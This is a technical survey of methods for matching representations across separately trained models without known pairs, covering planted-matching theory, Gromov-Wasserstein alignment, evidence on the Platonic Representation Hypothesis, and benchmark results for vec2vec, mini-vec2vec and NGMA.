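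### A hidden matching with noise

Theorems about the overlap come from *planted* models, where researchers generate the second cloud from the first and so know the true matching. They draw $n$ points $x_i$ from a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, shuffle them by $\pi$, rotate them by $Q$, and add noise:

$$y_i=Qx_{\pi(i)}+\sigma z_i.$$

Each $z_i$ is an independent standard Gaussian vector, so $\sigma=0.1$ means the noise in each coordinate is a tenth as large as the signal. Because of this noise, the distances between corresponding pairs in the permuted samples agree only approximately. The squares of these distances have a correlation of $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.99 for $\sigma=0.1$.

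In the easiest version, the researcher knows the rotation and only has to find the shuffle. The best estimate minimises the total squared distance between partners, which is an ordinary assignment problem with a fast solution. Kunisky and Niles-Weed (2021), in *Strong recovery of geometric planted matchings*, worked out how many errors it makes. Errors come mainly from points that are close together, because noise of size $\sigma$ can exchange two points that are about $\sigma$ apart. When $d$ is small compared with $\log n$, about $n^2\sigma^d$ pairs are that close. This gives two thresholds:

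- If $\sigma$ is much smaller than $n^{-2/d}$, there are practically no such pairs, and the matching is exactly right with high probability.
- If $\sigma$ lies between $n^{-2/d}$ and $n^{-1/d}$, the number of errors is roughly of order $n^2\sigma^d$. This is a vanishing share of the $n$ points as long as $\sigma$ is much smaller than $n^{-1/d}$.

For 10,000 points in four dimensions, the thresholds are $10{,}000^{-1/2}=0.01$ and $10{,}000^{-1/4}=0.1$. When $\sigma$ is small in four dimensions, exchanges of two points alone cause about $\tfrac{3}{16}n^2\sigma^4$ errors. Longer chains of exchanges add more, especially at the upper threshold.

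| Noise $\sigma$ | Correlation of squared distances | $n^2\sigma^4$ | Errors from exchanged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.99999 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.03 | 0.999 | 81 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 10,000 | about 1,900 |

A correlation of 0.99 sounds excellent, yet in this case nearly a fifth of the points end up wrong through simple exchanges alone.

Exact recovery tolerates much more noise in higher dimensions. For $d$ comparable to $\log n$, Kunisky and Niles-Weed prove exact recovery if $\sigma^2<1/(n^{4/d}-1)$, and this formula also approaches their conditions for much smaller and much larger $d$. With 10,000 points, the largest tolerable $\sigma$ is about 0.01 in dimension 4, 0.16 in dimension 10 and 4.5 in dimension 768. Recovery can succeed in the last case, even though the noise in every coordinate is more than four times as large as the signal, because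 each of the 768 coordinates provides independent evidence about which points match.

Points are farther apart in higher dimensions. This makes matching easier in the planted model, where the true partner is always present and is easier to tell from the other points. Matching independent samples gets harder, because the true partner is missing and no other point is close enough to replace it.

### When the rotation is unknown

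Without anchors, the rotation is also unknown. In *Random Graph Matching in Geometric Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) assume that the researcher sees only the inner products or squared distances within each cloud. They prove that when $d$ is much smaller than $\log n$, recovery is still possible below the same two noise thresholds, $n^{-2/d}$ and $n^{-1/d}$. They also prove that no method can do substantially better, even if it is given the coordinates and the rotation. In low dimensions, then, not knowing the rotation barely reduces the amount of noise that can be tolerated in principle.

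However, Wang and colleagues' estimator differs slightly from Gromov-Wasserstein. For each shuffle, both methods compute the $d\times d$ matrix of products between the coordinates of the matched points. Wang and colleagues choose the shuffle that maximises the sum of this matrix's singular values, which is the same as searching for the best shuffle and rotation together. Gromov-Wasserstein on inner products maximises the sum of the squared singular values. Wang and colleagues derive the squared version as an approximation for high noise, but their guarantee covers the unsquared one.

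Finding the best shuffle efficiently is a separate problem. For a fixed $d$, Wang and colleagues try a fine grid of rotations and solve an assignment problem for each. The search takes polynomial time in $n$, but the grid grows very quickly with $d$. *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs* (Even, Ganassali and colleagues, 2024) reports a later result by Gong and Li on a classical method that compares the eigenvectors of the two tables. The method succeeds when $\sigma$ is below the thresholds by a further factor of $d^3$, and its running time is at least of order $2^dn^3$. The factor $2^d$ is 1,024 in dimension 10 and about $10^{231}$ in dimension 768.

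For high dimensions, Even and colleagues prove that if $d\ge2\log n$, the best joint choice of shuffle and rotation has, with high probability, an overlap of at least

$$1-\max\left(60\sigma^2,\;c_1\frac dn,\;c_2\frac{\log n}{d\log d}\right),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are unspecified constants. With 100,000 points in dimension 768 and $\sigma=0.05$, the three terms are 0.15, $0.008c_1$ and $0.002c_2$. The theorem then guarantees that 85% of the points are correct, provided that the constants are moderate. The term $d/n$ means that the number of points has to be much larger than the dimension. Once $\sigma$ reaches 0.13, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, the bound guarantees nothing. This doesn't make recovery impossible at higher noise. It does leave a wide gap to the 4.5 that suffices when the rotation is known.

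The best joint choice of rotation and shuffle is again hard to compute. Even and colleagues propose starting from a convex relaxation and then alternating between the two, each of which is easy to estimate when the other is fixed. They prove that a single step is enough under additional conditions. They also warn against matching small random batches from each cloud, because two batches of $b$ points share only about $b^2/n$ true pairs. Batches of 1,000 from a collection of 100,000 share about ten. Such subsampling loses most of the advantage of permuted samples because it makes them nearly independent.

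In low dimensions, the problem is easier if success is measured, as Even and colleagues do, by the mean squared distance between each point's assigned partner and its true one, rather than by the number of exact matches. If $\sigma$ is much smaller than $d^{-1/2}$, one can recover the rotation and match most points approximately correctly, even when noise far above $n^{-1/d}$ makes the exact partners unrecoverable. The rotation may be all a researcher needs to translate new points from one model to another, but a near neighbour may be the wrong answer when carrying over a label attached to one particular point.

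Much less is known when only coarse information about the distances is available. *Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I* (2026) develops an efficient algorithm for points on a sphere when the only data is a graph whose edges show which points are close. It describes this problem as much less understood than testing for such geometry or recovering it.

### Differences that are not independent noise

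Even and colleagues chose the Gaussian model because it appeared to be the simplest one in which they could prove guarantees. Unlike that model, point clouds from trained networks have clusters and near-duplicates, and they vary much more in some directions than in others. A 768-dimensional cloud with most of its variation in ten directions may tolerate little more noise than a 10-dimensional one.

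The second departure is more serious. In the planted model, every point receives an independent random error, and these errors partly cancel when a method combines many distances. Two networks trained differently may instead disagree systematically. For example, one may place all animals farther apart than the other does. Averaging does not remove such a difference.

Suppose model A represents inputs as Gaussian points in a plane, with a standard deviation of 1.1 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Model B represents the same inputs the same way but stretches the second axis by 20%, so its standard deviations are 1.1 and 1.2. The inner products of corresponding pairs still have a correlation of 0.98. If the matrices contain inner products and there are very many points, the true matching has a cost of 0.194. Exchanging the axes, so that a point at $(u,v)$ in A is matched to whichever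 input B places near $(1.1v,\,1.09u)$, pairs the longer axis of A with the longer axis of B and gives a cost of only 0.097. With few points, the true matching may still have the lower cost, since wrong matchings distort the distances more in sparse samples, as explained earlier.

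## Do separately trained models share the same distances?

A Gromov-Wasserstein matching can be trusted only if the two models have nearly the same distances between points. Syrota and colleagues tested this on variational autoencoders, which learn a short code for each image and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. Training also pushes the codes towards a chosen distribution, called the prior. They trained models on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), some with a Gaussian prior and some with a more flexible one. When two models had the same training images but different priors, the Euclidean distances between codes correlated at only 0.71 for the digits and 0.61 for the clothing. Distances measured through the decoders correlated above 0.97.

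In the earlier example with a stretched axis, a wrong matching had a lower objective value than the correct one even though the correlation was 0.98. Correlations of 0.6 or 0.7 are therefore a serious problem for any method that relies on Euclidean distances.

### Measuring distance through the decoder

Suppose the images in a set differ only in brightness. Model A stores the brightness itself, and model B stores its square. Images with brightness 1, 2 and 3 have codes 1, 2 and 3 in A, and 1, 4 and 9 in B. Both decoders can reproduce the images perfectly, but the middle image is halfway between the others only in A.

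The *pullback metric* measures a small step in the space of codes by how much it changes the decoded image. Let $J$ be the decoder's Jacobian at a code, the matrix of derivatives of each pixel with respect to each code coordinate. A small step $v$ changes the image by about $Jv$, so the step's length is $\|Jv\|=\sqrt{v^\top J^\top J\,v}$, and the matrix $J^\top J$ is the pullback metric. A path's length is the sum of the lengths of its steps, and the distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them. In model B, the decoder turns a code $w$ into the brightness $\sqrt w$. A small step $dw$ has length $dw/(2\sqrt w)$, and adding up the steps from 4 to 9 gives $\sqrt9-\sqrt4=1$, the same distance as in model A.

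The same cancellation happens under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. If its Jacobian is $H$, the step $v$ becomes $Hv$ and the decoder's Jacobian becomes $JH^{-1}$, so their product is still $Jv$. Euclidean distances stay the same only if the change of coordinates is a rigid motion.

Syrota and colleagues approximate these distances. They average over eight decoders, because decoders disagree in regions without data, and this disagreement makes paths through those regions longer. They also measure the straight segment between two codes instead of searching for the shortest path, so they can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it.

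Pullback distances measure the distance between images in pixels along the data surface, so they leave out whatever the model itself contributes to the geometry. They help to find which code in B belongs to the same image as a code in A, but their agreement across models can't show whether the two models have learned to treat the same images as similar.

### What a language model would need

A language model has no decoder that turns a hidden state back into its input, and text has no equivalent of pixel distance. The nearest substitute is probably the model's prediction. The layers above a hidden state turn it into a score for every possible next token, and then into a probability distribution $p$. The *Fisher metric*, a standard measure of distance between nearby distributions, gives a step $v$ the squared length

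$$v^\top J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\right)J\,v,$$

where $J$ is now the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the hidden state. Syrota and colleagues use a Fisher metric for models of single cells, whose decoders output a distribution over gene counts.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, $J$ has about 410 million entries. One can compute $Jv$ without storing $J$, but 3,000 hidden states form 4.5 million pairs, and ten steps per pair would require 45 million passes through the upper layers.

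The conceptual problems are more serious. The effect of a hidden state depends on the other tokens in its context, so one would have to choose which context to hold fixed along the path between hidden states from two different sentences. A step that leaves the next token's probabilities unchanged has length zero, even if it affects later tokens. Two language models also make different predictions, often over different vocabularies, so their pullback distances may not agree. Syrota and colleagues tested only image and single-cell models. For language models, nearly all the evidence concerns Euclidean distances, cosines or lists of nearest neighbours.

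### Vision and language agree on coarse structure

Much of this evidence comes from the debate about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues tested it with 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image-caption pair, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, which would be about 0.01 by chance.

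*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with far more candidate neighbours. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be another car in both models because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make for the language model.

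*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that this collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. With a fixed number of neighbours, a larger collection makes the test stricter, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are all very close to it. This is correct, and the score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection. But pairs of models for the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same stricter test. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but not the fine arrangement inside them.

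For Gromov-Wasserstein matching, a more informative statistic is the rank correlation between the two models' tables of distances, known as representational similarity analysis (RSA). Koepke and colleagues computed it using photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and detailed captions generated for each photograph. The correlation was about 0.95 between two vision models from the same family and about 0.82 between the separate but related families DINOv2 and DINOv3. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. Measured with CKA, it was 83–92%, because a few directions with large variation dominate that measure. When the researchers kept only the three strongest directions in each model, the rank correlation between vision and language was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

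Two spaces can have distances with a rank correlation near 1 without being isometric. For example, squaring every distance in one model leaves the ranks unchanged but can change which matching minimizes the Gromov-Wasserstein objective.

### Scores that chance can inflate

CKA can also be high for unrelated representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The first is width, because more coordinates produce more chance correlations. For independent Gaussian vectors with $d$ coordinates, linear CKA on $n$ inputs is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that gives 0.43 for a width of 768 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096. The second is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper models have more chances to produce a high score.

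To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items of one model many times, recomputed the best score each time, and counted only what exceeded nearly all of the shuffled scores. After this correction, the trend for larger models to be more similar largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures. The models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances to those neighbours.

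You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the important contrast is between relations and distances, rather than between local and global structure. As a global counterpart to neighbour lists, they use the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Vision and language models shared many of the same links, and more capable models tended to share more. The researchers then weighted each shared link or neighbour by

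$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A-\log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are its rescaled lengths in the two models. The smaller $\tau$ is, the more closely the lengths have to agree. As they reduced $\tau$ from 1 to 0.0001, the alignment weakened and the trend with capability flattened. They got the same pattern with an approximate curved geometry estimated from the data, so Euclidean distance isn't solely to blame. The strictest setting is harsher than matching requires, however. At $\tau=0.01$, a link whose lengths differ by 10% already counts for almost nothing, whereas a matching can survive such errors if they are independent and the points are well separated.

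*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. It models a representation as a sum of directions for an item's attributes, such as "animal" or "red", plus noise. An item's attributes are facts about the item, so they are the same in all good models, but their strengths differ from model to model. Items that share many attributes are therefore neighbours in every model, but the distances between them depend on the strengths. The paper's experiments also suggest subtracting the mean vector from each model's representations, which consistently increased the alignment, and using frequent words, which aligned better than rare ones, presumably because the models had learned them from more examples.

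### Layers and captions

Agreement between models depends heavily on which layers are compared. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compares every layer of the vision model DINOv3 with every layer of the language model Qwen3-8B on Huh and colleagues' Wikipedia data. The best neighbour score was 0.143, between layers 21 and 30, compared with 0.538 for two vision models and about 0.5 for two language models. The final layers never gave the best score. About 100 directions captured most of the agreement between vision and language, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. Choosing layers and the number of directions is harder without anchors, because all these scores require known pairs.

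The evidence that better language models become more similar to vision models depends on the captions used. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the newer ones no longer followed this trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge* tested 21 and found that the correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its alignment with the vision model DINOv3 was 0.26 on short synthetic captions, 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed descriptions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so clean text seems to matter more than long text. These tests again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so they measure only coarse agreement.

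### A rotation in Jacobian space

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) reports a more positive result from comparing how directions inside a model affect its output. For each word, the paper finds the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at the current position or later. This direction is $J^\top u$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the final layer with respect to the chosen layer, averaged over many contexts, and $u$ is the word's output vector. The directions for all words form the model's Jacobian space, a cloud with one point per word. Because the models share a vocabulary, the correct matches between their points are known.

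They compared 23 language models from five families on 1,456 words, using a version of CKA corrected for the chance similarity described above. The average score over 207 pairs of models from different families was 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.64 for the output vectors alone and 0.002 for shuffled words. Agreement rose to 0.91 with a version that no linear change of coordinates can affect, which weights directions by how much the hidden states vary along them. Removing an arbitrary choice of coordinates made the models look more alike, as it did for the image models.

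Murphy and Brostow then compared the language models with 19 image classifiers trained without text. They fitted one rotation on several hundred class names and used it to map the directions for other classes from a language model into a classifier. Adding a direction mapped this way to the classifier's activations raised the score of the right class 84% as much as adding one mapped by the best linear map. On this basis, they claim that vision and language agree approximately up to a rotation.

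The rotation did almost as well as the best linear map, but both preserved only a small part of the effect. The rotated direction had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction for that class, and the best linear map had 27%. Vision models trained without labels, such as DINOv2, did not align with language models in Jacobian space at all. The researchers fitted every rotation on known words, so they didn't test whether anyone could find it from the distances alone.

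### When training provably gives the same distances

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that certain models do end up exactly a rotation apart. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns from *positive pairs*, such as two captions of one photograph. Training brings the two vectors of a pair together, while a second term prevents the model from giving every input the same vector. The theorem has four conditions:

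- There is a finite set of states of the world, and each kind of data shows every state in its own distinct way. A caption, for example, must determine the scene completely.
- The positive pairs connect the same states with the same probabilities in every kind of data.
- Each model reaches the exact optimum of its training objective on the whole population, not just on a sample.
- That optimum is unique up to a rotation.

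The proof treats both the image encoder and the text encoder as functions from states to vectors, which is possible because every state has its own image and its own caption. Both functions minimise the same training objective, and by the last condition any two minimisers differ only by a rotation.

Balestriero and LeCun prove the last condition for one type of JEPA, whose vectors have mean zero and identity covariance. Let $K$ be the matrix that records how often any two states form a positive pair, normalised by how common the states are. The optimal $k$-dimensional vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of $K$, excluding the constant one. They are unique up to a rotation if there is a gap $\delta$ between the last eigenvalue used and the next. If two kinds of data have matrices $K_1$ and $K_2$, the root-mean-square error between their optimal vectors after the best rotation is at most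 $(2\sqrt2/\delta)\,\|K_1-K_2\|_F$, where $\delta$ is the gap for $K_2$.

Under these conditions the distances agree exactly, so the Gromov-Wasserstein objective is zero at the true matching. But rotation doesn't change an identity covariance, so finding the correct rotation requires details of the point cloud that the covariance doesn't capture.

Real data violate the first condition, since a caption leaves out most of a photograph. Balestriero and LeCun trained the same text encoder in three ways on the captions of 29,000 photographs and compared its 32 main directions with DINOv2. After the best rotation, the mean squared error would be 0 for identical embeddings and about 64 for unrelated ones. The error was 33.5 for a JEPA trained on pairs of captions of the same photograph, 39.4 for one trained on fragments of a single caption, and 40.3 for next-token prediction. Pairing separate captions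 reduced the error, but the match was still far from an isometry. The experiment improved the training pairs only for text, since DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs.

The theorem does not cover next-token predictors, which include most language models. In the simplest case, their loss depends on a hidden state $h$ only through its inner products with the output vectors $w$ of the tokens. If we replace every $h$ by $Gh$ and every $w$ by $G^{-\top}w$, for any invertible matrix $G$, these inner products stay the same. $G$ can stretch one axis and shrink another, so two models with identical predictions can have very different distances between hidden states. The positive pairs for next-token predictors also differ from those in the theorem, because a prefix and its continuation share an author's wording as well as a subject.

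Murphy and Brostow point out that RMSNorm removes some of this freedom, leaving only rotations and a change of overall scale once the gains are folded into the next weights. This fixes the angles within one network, but it doesn't make them agree with the angles in a separately trained network. It is still an open question why a rotation works as well as it does between language models.

### Small and large language models

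Two models of different widths can have the same distances. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any layer acts on them. For each model, they computed the cosine similarities between the embeddings of 20,000 tokens. They then correlated these similarities between models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Most correlations were high in GPT-2 and Llama 3 and low in Gemma 2.

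Design choices can affect whether models share the same geometry. The smaller Llama 3 models use the same vectors to read and predict tokens, while those with 8 billion parameters or more learn a separate set for each. The vectors for predicting tokens had similar geometry across sizes, but the separate vectors for reading them did not. Lee and colleagues also expressed each token as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours. Most tokens had similar weights in models of different sizes, but for some the weights had nothing in common, so no matching method could place those tokens correctly. They may never have occurred in the training data and so kept their random initial vectors.

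For hidden layers, the evidence is less direct. Koepke and colleagues' same-modality pairs included the versions of OpenLlama with 3 and 13 billion parameters, so small and large models can share many close neighbours even among 15 million texts. They also compared six language models from different families on captions of photographs from the same class. The rank correlations between models were 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that language models agree on fine distinctions as well as broad ones. Murphy and Brostow compared 207 pairs in Jacobian space, including models with 160 million and 32 billion parameters. Agreement increased with size up to about one billion parameters and then levelled off, so very small models are probably the hardest to match. Lee and colleagues moved behaviour-changing directions between hidden layers of different-sized models, but they used a linear map, which can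 stretch distances, and fitted it on known tokens.

High similarity between hidden layers need not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports an average CKA of 0.612 after training and 0.864 before it. Networks with random weights resemble each other because they have similar architectures and process the same text. Murphy and Brostow found the opposite in Jacobian space, where replacing the trained layers with random ones reduced the agreement from 0.78 to 0.57. Untrained networks are therefore a necessary baseline, and whether training increases similarity depends on which vectors one compares.

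### The Gromov-Wasserstein cost as a similarity score

Some researchers ignore the coupling and use the lowest cost to measure how similar two representations are. In *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024), Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues computed it between the layers of one network. They first trained a small transformer block by block on a sum with three steps, so they knew which block computed which intermediate result. For each of the first two results, the output of the block that computed it had a lower cost than any other representation. In a BERT language model they had fine-tuned to classify reviews, the costs divided the twelve blocks into two groups, 1 to 8 and 9 to 12, and CKA gave a similar division.

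The layers of a transformer are similar partly because each layer adds an update to a running sum. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) shows that if the updates have the same covariance, the CKA between layers 8 and 9 is $8/9$ even when the updates are completely unrelated, because the two layers share eight updates. Neighbouring layers may have low Gromov-Wasserstein distances for the same reason.

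The Gromov-Wasserstein distance can also help in choosing which models to combine. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance*, wanted to predict which of 18 vision models would work best with a language model. Across more than 60 full training runs, the distance computed before training correlated more strongly with final performance than the vision model's size or accuracy did.

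However, a low score doesn't show that the coupling is right, because a wrong coupling can score about the same as the true one or lower, as with the mismatched image classes and the mirrored faces described earlier. If all distances in both clouds lie between 0.98 and 1.02, as can happen in high dimensions, every one-to-one matching scores below 0.002, including a random one.

Li and colleagues' own theorem has the same limitation. It concerns the best possible map from image vectors to text vectors and bounds how much this map can stretch distances by

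$$1+\frac{2\rho+GW_\infty}{r}.$$

Here $GW_\infty$ is the largest mismatch between distances under the best coupling, $r$ is the smallest distance between two image vectors, and $\rho$ is the largest distance between where the map sends an image and where the coupling sends it. If the coupling pairs images with the wrong texts, $\rho$ can be large even when $GW_\infty$ is zero. Computing $\rho$ requires knowing the true map.

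## How well does it work between models of the same kind of data?

The direct way to test a matching method is to take two models whose true pairs are known, run the method without those pairs, and count how many it recovers. The usual score is R@1, the share of test points for which the method ranks the true partner first. With 10,000 candidates, random guessing gives an R@1 of 0.0001.

### Words in two languages

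Early tests used word vectors. English and Spanish models learn from different sentences, but most common words in one language have a translation in the other, so the problem resembles matching permuted samples. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, filled each language's matrix with the cosine similarities between its words and ran the entropic algorithm. They used $\varepsilon=5\times10^{-5}$ and doubled it only if the computation failed numerically, so they needed no dictionary to tune it. For large vocabularies, they matched a subset of the words and used the coupling to fit a Procrustes map for the rest. Their translations were about as accurate as those of the best anchor-free methods of the time. *Geometry-aware Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Alignment of Word Embeddings* (2020) later reported better results with a different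 matching method.

Distant languages were much harder to match, at least for another anchor-free method. This method trains a linear map against a second network, which is trained to distinguish mapped vectors from real ones. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) found in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* that it translated 82% of test words correctly from English to Spanish and 0% from English to Estonian. It also did much worse when the two sets of text came from different domains, or when different algorithms had produced the vectors.

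Søgaard and colleagues attribute the poor results to the geometry of the word vectors, but the search also contributed. When they used identically spelled words as anchors, accuracy for Estonian rose to 31%, and about one in ten anchor-free runs did roughly as well. This means that a usable map existed but most runs failed to find it. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, draw a similar conclusion about methods that start from a rough matching and improve it. These methods scored 0% on English and Japanese because the first matching was too poor to improve. Neither study tested Gromov-Wasserstein, but its solvers also depend on where they start.

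### Translating between text encoders

A text encoder turns a passage into one vector, so that a search engine can compare passages by meaning. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced *vec2vec*, which learns to translate one encoder's vectors into another's. They trained each translator on a million passages encoded by one model and an independent sample of a million different passages encoded by the other.

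The translator is a neural network that passes through a space shared by both encoders. Its training combines several losses:

- **Adversarial losses.** Other networks try to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them. This makes the two distributions match.
- **Reconstruction and cycle losses.** A vector that goes into the shared space and back, or to the other encoder and back, should return to where it started.
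- **An inner-product loss.** The inner product of two vectors should stay the same after translation. This penalises the same kind of distortion as Gromov-Wasserstein does, but for a map instead of a coupling.

When Jha and colleagues removed either the cycle loss or the inner-product loss from one translator, its R@1 fell from 0.91 to 0.00. Preserving inner products was therefore necessary, but the translator also needed the cycle loss.

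The tests used five encoders with 768 dimensions each and batches of 8,192 passages. Of the 20 possible translations, 14 were between encoders built on different pretrained networks, and vec2vec's R@1 on these ranged from 0.82 to more than 0.99. The other six were between encoders that were both built on BERT. These six provide little evidence about the method, because leaving the vectors unchanged already gave an R@1 of at least 0.99.

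Success depended on the random start and on the data. Only three of 15 training runs between encoders built on different networks reached an R@1 of 0.80 in the time allowed. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs, and a researcher without known pairs would need some other way to recognise a good one. R@1 was 0.01 with only 10,000 passages from one of the encoders instead of a million, and 0.81 with 50,000. Translators trained on Wikipedia passages also did much worse on hospital records, where R@1 between encoders built on different networks ranged from 0.01 to 0.60.

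Even imperfect translations can reveal private information. Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of 50 company emails into the space of a known encoder and reconstructed text from them. Using a language model to evaluate the results, they found that for some pairs of encoders, up to 80% of the reconstructions leaked something about the original email.

### Did Gromov-Wasserstein fail on text?

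Jha and colleagues also report an optimal-transport baseline, the best of several methods, which had an R@1 of 0.00 on all 14 translations between different pretrained networks. Three of the methods (the Hungarian algorithm, earth mover's distance and Sinkhorn's algorithm) solve the ordinary transport problem, using the cosine between a vector from one encoder and a vector from the other. That cosine is meaningless if the encoders use unrelated coordinates, so these three could not have worked. The others were Gromov-Wasserstein with and without the entropic penalty, which they ran with several settings.

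Gromov-Wasserstein was the best of these methods in all 14 cases, but not by much. The average rank it gave the true partner ranged from 2,664th to 3,888th out of 8,192, where guessing would give about 4,096th. This is a failure, because both sides had encoded the same passages, and such permuted samples are in theory the easy case.

The cause is less clear. Jha and colleagues don't specify which matrices, values of $\varepsilon$ or starting couplings they tried. They also don't report the objective value of the true matching, which would show whether the solver failed or the encoders' distances differed too much. A later method for the same task suggests both problems can be avoided.

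### Matching clusters first

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the adversarial training with a few classical steps:

1. Centre the vectors of each encoder and scale them to length 1.
2. Divide each cloud into 20 clusters and compute the cosines between the cluster centres within each cloud.
3. Find the one-to-one matching $\pi$ of the centres that maximises $\sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$, where $S^A$ and $S^B$ are the tables of cosines.
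4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thirty times with new clusters, and describe every vector by its cosines to all the matched centres, as in relative representations.
5. Pair each vector from A with the average of the 50 vectors from B that have the most similar descriptions, and fit a Procrustes map to these pairs.
6. Apply the map, pair each translated vector with its nearest neighbours in B, and refit. Repeat this many times, then make one last correction using 500 clusters.

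Step 3 is the permutation form of the Gromov-Wasserstein problem for 20 equally weighted points. Dar solves it with a local search that swaps the partners of two points at a time, a move the entropic loop couldn't make when it got stuck on the 3-4-5 triangle. Dar restarts the search 30 times and keeps the best result.

With about 26,000 sentences per encoder and none shared, R@1 among 8,192 candidates was between 0.96 and 1.00 for all 20 translations. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec. One pair of encoders often converged to a worse solution with 20 clusters, so Dar used 30. Translation in one direction still failed occasionally, with an R@1 of about 0.90.

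These translations were far from exact, with an average cosine of only 0.49 to 0.71 between a translated vector and its true partner. The true partner still ranked first because unrelated vectors in a centred, high-dimensional cloud have a cosine near 0. If the encoders differed by independent Gaussian noise, as in the planted model, cosines of 0.49 to 0.71 would mean that their squared distances correlated at only 0.24 to 0.50.

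This may explain why matching clusters worked and matching 8,192 single passages didn't. A cluster centre averages about 1,300 vectors, which cancels much of the noise, and 20 points are far easier to search than thousands. Dar takes the failed baseline as a sign that transport methods are insufficient even as a first step, but also thinks Gromov-Wasserstein might have worked on clusters. That seems likely, since step 3 has the same objective.

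### Image models with different priors

Syrota and colleagues matched individual points directly, but measured distances through the decoders. Their method, Neural Gromov-Monge Alignment (*NGMA*), uses no known pairs at any step. It computes a coupling by following the path from the linear program to entropic Gromov-Wasserstein, then trains one small network to map A's space to B's and another to map back. Each network starts from the best rotation under the coupling. Training pushes the two maps to preserve pullback lengths, follow the coupling and invert each other. NGMA then refits the networks on pairs of points that both maps agree on, and keeps the version that produces the most mutual nearest neighbours among held-out points.

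The tests of NGMA used the variational autoencoders for digits and clothing described earlier, and others for faces (CelebA). Each dataset had separate images for training the models, fitting the alignment and testing it. All models of a dataset were trained on the same images but from different random starts, and some had different priors. To fit the alignment, each model encoded its own 3,000 images, or 7,500 for faces, and no image was used by more than one model. The task in testing was to find the true partner among 10,000 images, or 19,962 for faces.

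The table compares NGMA's R@1 with that of the best competing method without pairs or labels, the best method that used class labels, and a rotation fitted on thousands of true pairs. The competitors without labels included mini-vec2vec and *Rosetta*, which also fits a rotation. The methods with labels used each class's average vector as an anchor.

| Data and priors | NGMA | Best without labels | Best with labels | Rotation from true pairs |
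|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, both Gaussian | 0.967 | 0.941 | 0.525 | 0.955 |
| Digits, both flexible | 0.989 | 0.930 | 0.552 | 0.936 |
| Digits, different priors | 0.955 | 0.571 | 0.319 | 0.512 |
| Clothing, both Gaussian | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.159 | 0.782 |
| Clothing, both flexible | 0.979 | 0.656 | 0.355 | 0.747 |
| Clothing, different priors | 0.871 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 0.071 |
| Faces, both Gaussian | 0.804 | 0.567 | 0.445 | 0.993 |
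| Faces, both flexible | 0.818 | 0.616 | 0.387 | 0.995 |
| Faces, different priors | 0.818 | 0.757 | 0.220 | 0.990 |

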